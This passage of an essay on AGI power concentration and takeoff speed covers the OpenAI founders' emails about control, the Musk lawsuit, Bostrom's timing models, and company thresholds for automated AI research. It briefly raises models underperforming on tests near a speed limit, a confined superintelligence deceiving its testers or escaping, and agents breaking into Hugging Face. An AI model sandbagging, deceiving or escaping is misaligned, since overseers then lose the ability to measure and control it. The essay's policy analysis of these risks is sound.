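OpenAI's founders wanted to stop any one company, particularly Google, from controlling AGI. In June 2015, Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk a project that would use AI for "individual empowerment", because a future with widely distributed power seemed safest to him. In the same email, he suggested that five people, including himself and Musk, should decide how to use the technology whenever the right use wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to everything. In February 2016, he wrote that Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him extreme stress and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

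OpenAI's early answer was to share its research. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published emails warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe, and linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on Scott Alexander's blog. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied within an hour.

Sutskever began by summarising the essay's argument. If a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with an enormous amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI, which would then go through a hard takeoff. He concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that OpenAI didn't have to share the science. In the short term he still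 favoured sharing everything, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever was describing someone else's scenario, which he found serious enough to affect the company's plans, but the email doesn't show that he expected a hard takeoff. Speed matters to the argument because, in a slow takeoff, other people with similar systems would have time to notice the unsafe AI and respond.

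In March 2024, OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* used this exchange to show that Musk had never expected the company to give AGI away. The main text quotes the lines about being less open but leaves out the sentence about a hard takeoff, and with it the safety argument that led to those lines.

Greg Brockman, another co-founder, defended wide distribution two months after Sutskever's email. In a draft answer to a *Wired* fact checker, he wrote that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check", though he added that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology. His argument works only if the agents remain about equal, and in a hard takeoff a lead of a few months could make one of them far stronger than the rest. Secrecy keeps the technology from the unscrupulous person in Sutskever's email, but it gives the few people who know the secret more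 power than anyone can check. A hard takeoff makes both dangers worse. OpenAI's founders soon disagreed about who those few people should be.

### The warning about an "AGI dictatorship"

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised that building AGI would cost billions of dollars, more than they could raise as a charity, so they began to negotiate over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), Musk asked for most of the shares, initial control and the job of chief executive.

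Musk described his plan for the board in mid-September. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or perhaps 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. With 16 members he would have a quarter of the votes, the minimum he said he was comfortable with.

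He also proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of his four appointees could therefore have blocked every new director and preserved his majority. He may not have intended this, and he wrote that he should probably lose if everyone else on the board was against him. But the promised reduction in his power would have depended on his own appointees agreeing to admit new directors.

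On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email signed "Greg & Ilya". They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he said he hated the job. They feared he would keep his power as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended now.

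OpenAI's goal, they continued, was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk was afraid that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, and they shared his fear. They said it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when other structures could avoid the risk. They objected to Musk having that power even if he never used it.

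Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. In 2017 they were predicting this about a company with a few dozen employees who were hard to replace. Their argument would be far more convincing at a company whose AI can do all the research, because even a mass resignation might hardly slow the company down.

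Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had nearly accepted the terms because they expected their shares to make them rich, and that Altman had resisted while they were ready to ignore the question of control. They also distrusted Altman, asking whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied within ten minutes that this was "the final straw" and that discussions were over. He left OpenAI's board the following February.

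### What the lawsuit added

Musk founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023. The following year he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity he had funded into a business for their own gain. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

Altman testified in May that Musk had at one point asked for 90% of OpenAI's shares. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026) reports that the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and he replied that it might pass to his children. Altman called this "hair-raising". He said Musk had offered to reduce his control over time but wouldn't commit to it in writing. In Altman's experience with start-ups, founders of successful companies rarely gave up power. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon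 Musk left OpenAI* that he believed Musk would have kept long-term control.

Sutskever gave a more ordinary explanation of what Musk wanted, testifying that Musk felt his other businesses had suffered whenever he gave up some control. If that is right, a person can seek absolute control of AGI without wanting to rule the world, just by applying a management habit that has worked before.

Musk's lawyers turned the 2017 email against Altman by reading out its questions about his motives. Musk testified that an untrustworthy person in charge of AI would be a very big danger to the whole world, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). So each man warned the court against giving the other too much power over AI. They are rivals with billions of dollars at stake, so neither is a reliable witness about the other's character. The emails are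 better evidence of what the founders feared because the founders wrote them before the dispute, although OpenAI chose which ones to publish in its own posts.

The trial also covered November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, over concerns about his leadership. Nearly all of the company's staff then threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't make the decision last. The episode also shows that employees don't always use their power to restrain a leader.

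The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. After less than two hours, a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports. Musk said he would appeal. In August the two sides were still in mediation, with his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims undecided, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The dispute was about promises made in 2015, but no court heard it until 2026, and the court then ruled only on the deadline. This gives little reason to hope that courts would enforce a developer's promise to share control after an eight-month takeoff.

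### The case for a single power

Fear of an AI monopoly helped create the current AI race. OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind, so they built a competitor, and Musk later built another. A project with no rivals could take as long as it needed to make its AI safe.

A singleton could also stop others from building dangerous AI or weapons. Suppose that superintelligence lets its owner design a plague that could kill nearly everyone, and that each owner has a 0.1% chance a year of releasing one, through malice, madness or accident. The chance of a release within a century is about 10% with one owner, 63% with ten independent owners, and nearly 100% with a hundred. If defences against such weapons are poor, distributing superintelligence widely looks reckless.

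Rivalry between several superintelligent powers has other dangers. They could fight a war with weapons much worse than nuclear ones, or threaten one another so often that a false alarm starts one. Each would be under pressure to let AI make military decisions, because waiting for a person would be too slow. Ordinary people might not be any freer either. If five dictators with AI divided the world, their governments would balance one another's power, but their citizens would be as helpless as under a single dictator.

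These are serious arguments, but the plague calculation assumes that the owners neither deter nor watch one another. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. That record is partly luck, and deterrence does little against someone willing to die. But the risk from ten owners who inspect each other's laboratories could be much lower than 63%.

A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, can be a democracy or a strongly enforced treaty. Nearly all the benefits come from having one set of rules that everyone must obey, and that doesn't require one person or company to write them. A hard takeoff makes the better kinds of singleton less likely, because countries need time to agree on a treaty, while a leading project can take power without anyone's agreement.

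### A six-month monopoly

Imagine a developer that builds an obedient superintelligence six months before anyone else. Its chief executive is honest and wants the best for humanity. She believes that each of her three rivals has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe with its own superintelligence.

If she does nothing, she faces a 27% chance that at least one of them will do so. She could spend the six months on defences, such as repairing the world's software and preparing for new diseases, and offer her rivals her safety methods. That would help, but factories and hospitals may not be able to put the defences in place that quickly. Disabling her rivals' projects would bring the 27% close to zero, and her AI tells her it can do this without hurting anyone.

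On the singleton view, she should accept. She has the safest AI in the world, she trusts herself, and a catastrophe can't be undone. She intends to hand power to an elected body as soon as the danger has passed.

However, the danger doesn't pass after six months. Other companies and countries still know that superintelligence is possible, and one of them will try again unless she stops it. Her reason for taking control in the first month is just as good in the seventh month and the seventh year. She could hand her power to an elected body, but voters might choose someone less careful than she is. So a monopoly that was going to end by itself becomes permanent because she is concerned for other people's safety.

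A well-meaning leader might use an obedient AI to disable her rivals as a safety measure and promise to step down after six months. An ambitious liar would do and say the same things, so nobody else could tell whether she meant well. People would discover the difference only when the time came to hand over power, and by then they couldn't force either leader to do it. A rival government might therefore attack during the first few weeks, even though the well-meaning leader would have kept her word.

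Her good character also doesn't guarantee good successors. If each successor has a 5% chance of being a tyrant, the chance of at least one tyrant among the first ten successors is 40%. Musk's co-founders raised this problem when they asked what would happen if he died. She could avoid the problem by leaving the AI in charge with fixed instructions, but then any mistake in her values would last as long as the instructions did.

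Someone who controls a superintelligence that obeys only her can justify taking emergency power for six months more easily than she can justify the unchecked power she would have afterward. The singleton view is right that she could prevent a disaster that a balance of power might allow. But whether the world should want her to do so depends mainly on whether anyone could make her give up control when the six months end. That would require limits on her power that were already working when her monopoly began, such as other people whose approval the AI needs before it acts. She could agree to new limits later, but nobody could hold her to them.

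## The case for moving fast

If superintelligence could cure fatal diseases, a slower takeoff would mean more people die of them before the cures arrive. Supporters of speed add that a delay could make the eventual takeoff more abrupt or let a less careful developer get there first. Some people also think a sudden transition would be easier to regulate than a gradual one. Several of these arguments favour reaching AGI soon, but not necessarily a short takeoff afterwards.

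### Deaths during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. Other writers had compared it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom replies that doing nothing is fatal too. About 170,000 people die every day.

The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion. About 62 million people, or 0.76%, die each year. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute, gives a nearly identical rate of 7.7 deaths per 1,000. If AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. Among people alive now, the delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points,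 for example from 10% to 9.24%.

If the new medicines took five years to reach everyone, the result would hardly change, because a one-year delay would still mean that people stopped dying a year later. The same calculation applies to the length of a takeoff. Stretching one from eight months to three years delays its end by 28 months, so doing so would have to lower the risk by about 1.8 percentage points to break even.

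Other assumptions matter more:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents every death, and only people alive now count | 0.76 points |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| The risk of extinction starts at 20% | 0.6 points |
| AI prevents deaths but doesn't extend normal lifespans | 0.19 points |
| The next 600 years of births also count | 0.07 points |

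A high starting risk lowers the break-even because the people who die during the delay might not have survived the launch either. The fourth row counts years of life instead of lives. It assumes that the people who die in a given year, who are mostly old, would otherwise have lived ten more years, while the average living person has 40 left. If AI could keep everyone young for centuries, old and young would lose about the same amount by dying, and the break-even would return to 0.76. The last row assumes 132 million births every year, the 2025 figure in Our World in Data's *Births and deaths* (2023).

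Whether a year of safety work can reduce the risk that much depends on how high the risk is to begin with. If the risk is 20% and the work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by 2 percentage points, well above the break-even. If the risk is 2%, the same work lowers it by only 0.2 points, and the delay causes more deaths among people alive now than it prevents.

People also differ widely from this average. Someone with a 10% chance of dying in the next year would need the delay to cut the risk by about 10 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, with about a 0.07% chance of dying, would need less than a tenth of a point. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best date earlier still.

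### When a pause is worth most

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then more than 40. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

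These limits show when the average lifespan rises, which doesn't make the risk acceptable. The same arithmetic would favour a machine that was certain to kill 96% of people and gave everyone else 1,400 years. Nor does anyone have to choose between now and never, so Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait while safety work reduces the risk:

best wait = (1/s) · ln[ p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk of extinction from launching today, and s is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong lists results that include these:

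| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The best wait is longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow, and very fast work is soon finished. The best wait also depends on how much people value the distant future. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, counting each year of life 3% less than the year before raises the best wait from zero to 29 years.

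However, the model overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive now are young enough that their deaths are decades away. With the real rate of 0.76%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, but the correct wait is much closer to a decade than to eight months.

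Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause after it. He expects safety work to go much faster once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5% a year for the five years before AGI, then at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then by 25% over the following year, and more slowly after that. Those 3.6 months reduce the risk as much as seven years at the pre-AGI rate would. In this scenario, the best pause is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and 16 months if it is 50%.

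He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The rates are his assumptions, since nobody has measured how quickly safety work reduces the risk of extinction. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and Clark (2026) repeats this warning in his summary of the paper in *Import AI 445*.

This argument supports short timelines but does little to support a hard takeoff. Adding a nine-month pause to an eight-month takeoff would more than double its length. Bostrom's pause comes before full deployment, so a developer could in principle build a superintelligence quickly and keep it confined while people studied it. But those people would be testing a system far more capable than themselves, which might be able to deceive them or escape. The first months after AGI are most useful for safety if the system stays near human level.

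### Future generations and consent

Bostrom's 2026 models include only people already alive, whereas in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he counted everyone who might ever live. As he now summarises that paper, even very long delays can be best on this view if they make extinction less likely. If a successful future would last a billion years, delaying it by one year loses a billionth of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

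Delay is still risky on this view, because something else might wipe out humanity in the meantime. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay must cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder (2021) weighed the two dangers this way in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity.

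In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's decision to leave out future people and to focus on well-being instead of what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

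Critics in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar points. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality, and that humanity would probably be extinct by now if they had. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this moral view as a whole, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. Another participant defended him by pointing out that people spend far more on themselves and their living relatives than on distant generations.

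That defence shows that people care more about the living, but Bostrom's calculation works only if they give later generations no weight at all. If each future person counts even a tenth as much as a living one, including 600 years of births lowers the break-even from 0.76 to about 0.4 points.

### Stored-up progress

Chip factories can keep running during a pause in AI training. If the compute available for training quadruples each year and governments ban large training runs for two years, developers can build a model with 16 times as much compute as their last one when the ban ends. Without the ban, they would have taken two fourfold steps, with a year to study the result of the first. People call this stored-up compute an overhang. New research ideas can also pile up during a pause.

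Altman used this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement of OpenAI's strategy. He wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. Short timelines would leave less of an overhang, and they seemed "more amenable to coordination". Supporters of this view pointed out that only a few companies were then at the frontier, all Western and most willing to talk about safety. They also thought that a month during the takeoff was worth more than a month before it, so it made sense to give up some early months to gain later ones.

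If half of ordinary progress comes from compute, and a six-month ban stops everything except chip production, developers would recover roughly three months of progress soon after it ended. The ban would therefore give people six more months now but take away three later. On Bostrom's assumptions, a month just after AGI is worth about two years before it, so this could be a terrible trade. But developers would use up the extra chips soon after the ban ended. If AGI were still several years away, the three months would be lost before the takeoff began and wouldn't shorten it. The danger is greatest if the ban ends just before or during a takeoff.

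If AGI arrives later, the world could also have more chips by then. If the supply quadruples each year, AGI that comes two years later could start with 16 times as many AI researchers. With the exponent of 0.6 from the earlier examples, those researchers would make software progress about five times as fast. This is a serious reason to worry about slowing research while chip production continues.

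The surge in compute since 2023 has weakened Altman's case. He assumed the supply of chips would grow regardless of what AI companies did, so moving quickly would use it up. But each successful model attracted more money for chips and data centres, so fast progress helped create the huge supply that a takeoff could now use. Fast progress didn't keep AI in a few hands either, since the best freely downloadable models were still close behind the frontier in late 2025.

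The same surge makes the warning about pauses more important. Many more chip orders and data centres are in progress now than in 2023, so a ban that covered only training would build up an overhang much faster. One response is to limit hardware as well, which may be easier than limiting software because making advanced chips depends on a few companies in a few countries. Altman wanted AGI early so that the takeoff would be slow, although takeoff speed may depend mostly on the technology rather than on companies' choices.

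### A visible threshold

Gradual danger can be hard to act on. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, and the last one caused no catastrophe, officials have little reason to stop at any particular step. As businesses and governments come to depend on AI, stopping also becomes more disruptive. A single dramatic threshold would give officials one decision to make and one project to watch.

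Physics has two precedents for taking a catastrophic risk seriously before a clear point of no return. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Later, physicists examined whether collisions at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could threaten the Earth. In both cases, they concluded that the danger was negligible or very unlikely, so neither case shows whether anyone would have stopped a valuable project because of a 5% risk.

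AI also has no equivalent of the test date. Nobody knows which improvement would start a hard takeoff, and the public might learn of it only through a leak, as in *AI 2027*. Regulators cannot use a threshold that outsiders recognise only after a developer has crossed it.

Weaker systems can provide evidence before anyone reaches such a point, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Officials can also set a clear threshold during gradual progress by deciding in advance that a developer must stop when its system passes a particular test. Still, the case for a sudden threshold is right that people often get used to warnings, so governments could waste all the extra chances to act that a slow takeoff gives them.

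### The careful leader

If somebody is going to build superintelligence, it matters who finishes first. A careful developer that slows down may let a careless one overtake it. Haggstrom criticises Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for taking a version of this position. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described the dangers of AI at length but, in Haggstrom's account, insisted that pushing forward was the only way.

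The argument depends on how much safety the careful developer gives up to stay ahead. Suppose it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it takes its time and a 20% chance if it rushes, while its careless rival has a 30% chance either way. If rushing gives the careful developer an 80% chance of finishing first, the total risk is 22%. If slowing down cuts that chance to 50%, the total risk is 20%, so slowing down is slightly better. But if the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe is 60%, the total risk is 28% for rushing and 35% for slowing down, so rushing is better.

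Most developers probably believe they are more careful than their rivals. OpenAI's founders thought so when they set out to compete with DeepMind, and their rivals could reason the same way about them. A company that speeds up because it distrusts the others gives them a reason to speed up too, as in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. In the example, the rival's chance of catastrophe might then rise above 30%.

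A lead also does nothing for safety until the leader uses it to pause. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If risk fell at the rate he assumes for the first months after AGI, a two-month pause would cut a 20% risk to about 16%. That reduction is large relative to the break-even, but the leading companies may not have even a two-month lead.

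Finishing first also doesn't stop the careless rival from finishing second, so the leader would face the same choice as the chief executive with the six-month monopoly. It could share its safety methods instead of disabling the rival's project, but Binder warns that sharing them might not always reduce the risk. People who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks than are best for humanity. For example, a reckless developer that would never launch a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone might launch it once borrowed safety methods had reduced the chance to 20%.

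## Ways to slow the transition

Ord lists several ways to restrict recursive self-improvement, including human control over the research, limits on how much capability may rise each month, enforced pauses at set levels, and bans on some approaches. Governments could make these rules law, the industry could adopt them as common practice, or a company could impose them on itself. Limits on compute would also slow self-improvement. So far, the most specific rules on automated research are in companies' own policies, and Anthropic may already have crossed its own threshold.

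### How each restriction would work

Any restriction requires someone to measure something, usually inside a company that would prefer to keep it private.

| Restriction | What someone must measure | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on capability gained per month | Test scores of unreleased models | Outside evaluators with access to the models |
| Pause at a set level | Whether a model can do certain tasks, or how fast research is moving | Outside evaluators or a regulator |
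| Human control over automated research | Which decisions people make, and how long they spend on them | Auditors with access to the company's logs |
| Cap on compute | Numbers of chips, electricity use and the size of training runs | Inspectors, chip makers and other governments |
| Ban on some forms of self-improvement | What AI systems did to build their successors | Auditors, and employees who report breaches |

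A speed limit on AI progress is the most direct way to slow the takeoff. If AI could never progress at more than twice the old pace, a takeoff could happen in eight months only if AGI and superintelligence were no more than 16 months apart at the old pace.

But progress is hard to measure over short periods. Suppose the limit allows a test score to rise 2 points a month, and each measurement can be wrong by up to 2 points. A developer that gains 2 points in a month could appear to have gained 6 or lost 2. Over a year the permitted gain is 24 points, so the same errors matter much less, but an eight-month takeoff would be over before inspectors had a year of data. Developers also finish new models months apart, so capability rises in jumps. A company close to the limit would also have a reason to make its models do badly on the test.

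A pause threshold has to leave a safety margin, because a developer that tests a model only after training it may find that it has already gone too far. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, set this margin at a sixfold increase in effective compute. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. Faster research makes any margin run out sooner. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. At twice the pace it lasts about five months, and at ten times the pace about one.

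Requiring human control can limit speed without anyone having to measure capability. In the earlier example, a ten-day round of research includes two days of human review. If the law required those two days, AI could never make the round more than five times as fast, even if it did everything else instantly.

Luuk tested mandatory delays in a simulation of agents searching for discoveries. In a purely digital setting, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When 10 of the 100 possible discoveries needed authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. The delays slowed the superintelligent agent proportionally more because it wasted little time otherwise. Luuk assumed that agents couldn't get around the authorisation, and warns that protection is weaker in digital work, where tests are quick. AI research is mostly digital. Human control can also become a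 formality if reviewers approve work they don't understand, or if a company runs so many projects at once that nobody reads the results.

Compute is the easiest of these things to count, but a fixed cap weakens as software improves. If software efficiency doubles every three months, a developer can do 16 times as much with the same chips after a year. Taking chips away also slows research less than proportionally. With the exponent of 0.6 used earlier, a developer left with a tenth of its compute would still make software progress a quarter as fast. Slowing a project from ten times the old pace back to the old pace would require removing about 98% of its compute.

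A ban must clearly define what it forbids. Regulators could ban AI systems from training a successor without human approval, or from reasoning in a form that people can't read. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would outlaw the coding tools that developers already use every day. But a company could evade a narrow ban by splitting a forbidden project into small steps and having an employee approve each one.

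### Anthropic's line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks whose current version took effect in July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would reach it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there were a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably came from automated research.

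Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one. To meet this definition, the company must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would. That pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress.

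Doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold total gain. At twice the pace, the total gain would be 81-fold.

The policy attaches several safeguards to this threshold:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of critical AI development, which AI searches for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems
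- systematic tests of the models' alignment
- an internal team that finds more ways around the models' safeguards than the outsiders the company pays to look for them
- published risk reports that at least one independent expert has reviewed

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its present policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans don't include a pause, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and include ensuring that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use the company's models to help cause a catastrophe.

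According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. The policy calls those goals public targets, not hard commitments, and some are easier to meet than they sound. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal of launching its security projects, but launching a project to stop state-backed thieves doesn't mean the project can stop them. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the document is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

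### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR then calculated the figure from the company's private data and got 1.97. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 11 days of ordinary progress a year. But METR's overall estimate in November ranged from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

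Ord argues that the true figure might be lower because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the calculation allows for that jump, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

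METR's doubling alone doesn't show that the threshold has been reached, because the policy uses a stricter comparison. METR's baseline may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic, while the policy's baseline is the fastest pace the company has sustained. But the policy also counts an expected doubling, which makes the threshold easier to reach. A company that measured 1.97 in August and expected AI to help more with its next models would have had a strong case that it had already reached the threshold.

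Anthropic has had trouble with this kind of judgement before. In February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR reviewed the risk report for that model and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and, in summarising it, had counted one missing answer as a "no".

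In an amended filing for its sale of shares on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also wrote that no current model had crossed the threshold and that it was still evaluating the data (UA.News, *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*). Anthropic admitted that it hadn't always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and might miss another, which is a serious weakness in any plan that depends on noticing one.

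On 5 November McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that within weeks the company would publish an analysis of its pace, say where it stood against the policy, and announce new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat. Rodriguez reports that a later filing goes further than the one of 2 November and says Anthropic has now crossed its line, based on the current pace and what it expects of its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications but didn't say what it would do.

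One possible way to slow the transition is a rule that keeps people in control when AI designs and builds its successors. Anthropic told investors that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude do this work safely without meaningful human oversight. UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering updating its policy to include such a rule.

### Other companies' lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set out similar thresholds in 2025. Both companies can revise these documents, as Anthropic has repeatedly revised its own.

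| Developer | Pace that counts | Level of automation that counts | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the old pace, observed or expected | Models could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost | Security, monitoring, alignment tests and outside review |
| OpenAI | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist | Halt development until adequate safeguards are defined |
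| Google DeepMind | Substantially above the historical pace, with doubling as an example | AI could replace any of its AI research teams at similar cost | Stronger security against theft of the model, and a safety case |

OpenAI's response is the strictest, but its speed criterion would be met much later. If going from AGI to superintelligence would take three years at the ordinary pace of progress, AI that sped up progress 4.5 times could get there in eight months without meeting the criterion, which is a fivefold speedup. The other criterion, a superhuman research scientist, might be met earlier. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, for models as useful to each researcher as a strong mid-career engineer, but that one requires better security, not a halt.

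A common definition would make the thresholds easier to enforce. A doubling of pace could meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. The company with the lower threshold then has to act before its rivals, which gives it a reason to interpret its own rules loosely.

### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay whose title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). He expected progress to seem fast even at the slower pace.

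Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside the leading companies with access like that of employees, so they could tell a company's rivals, and perhaps the public, whether it was keeping to an agreed pace. Second, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, which would remove some of the pressure to race. Third, countries would cooperate to deal with developers abroad.

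The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Altman also supported embedded evaluators. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, which sells the chips most developers use, rejected the call for a slowdown. President Trump also rejected it and vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

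The agreement among the companies hasn't produced a common speed limit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the share prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators whatever others do, but wants the other measures to apply across the industry. He also reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement central to the business, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that a draft called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to stay competitive.

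Anthropic released two new versions of Claude on 9 November, less than two months after the essay. The next day it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, as Observer reports. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, more than twice the revenue Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic could still slow down and use the computers to serve customers. But it has to pay for them either way, so a slowdown that lost it customers would be very expensive. In mid-November it sold shares worth $81.3 billion, according to tv3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*, and the new shareholders will expect a return.

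### What governments require

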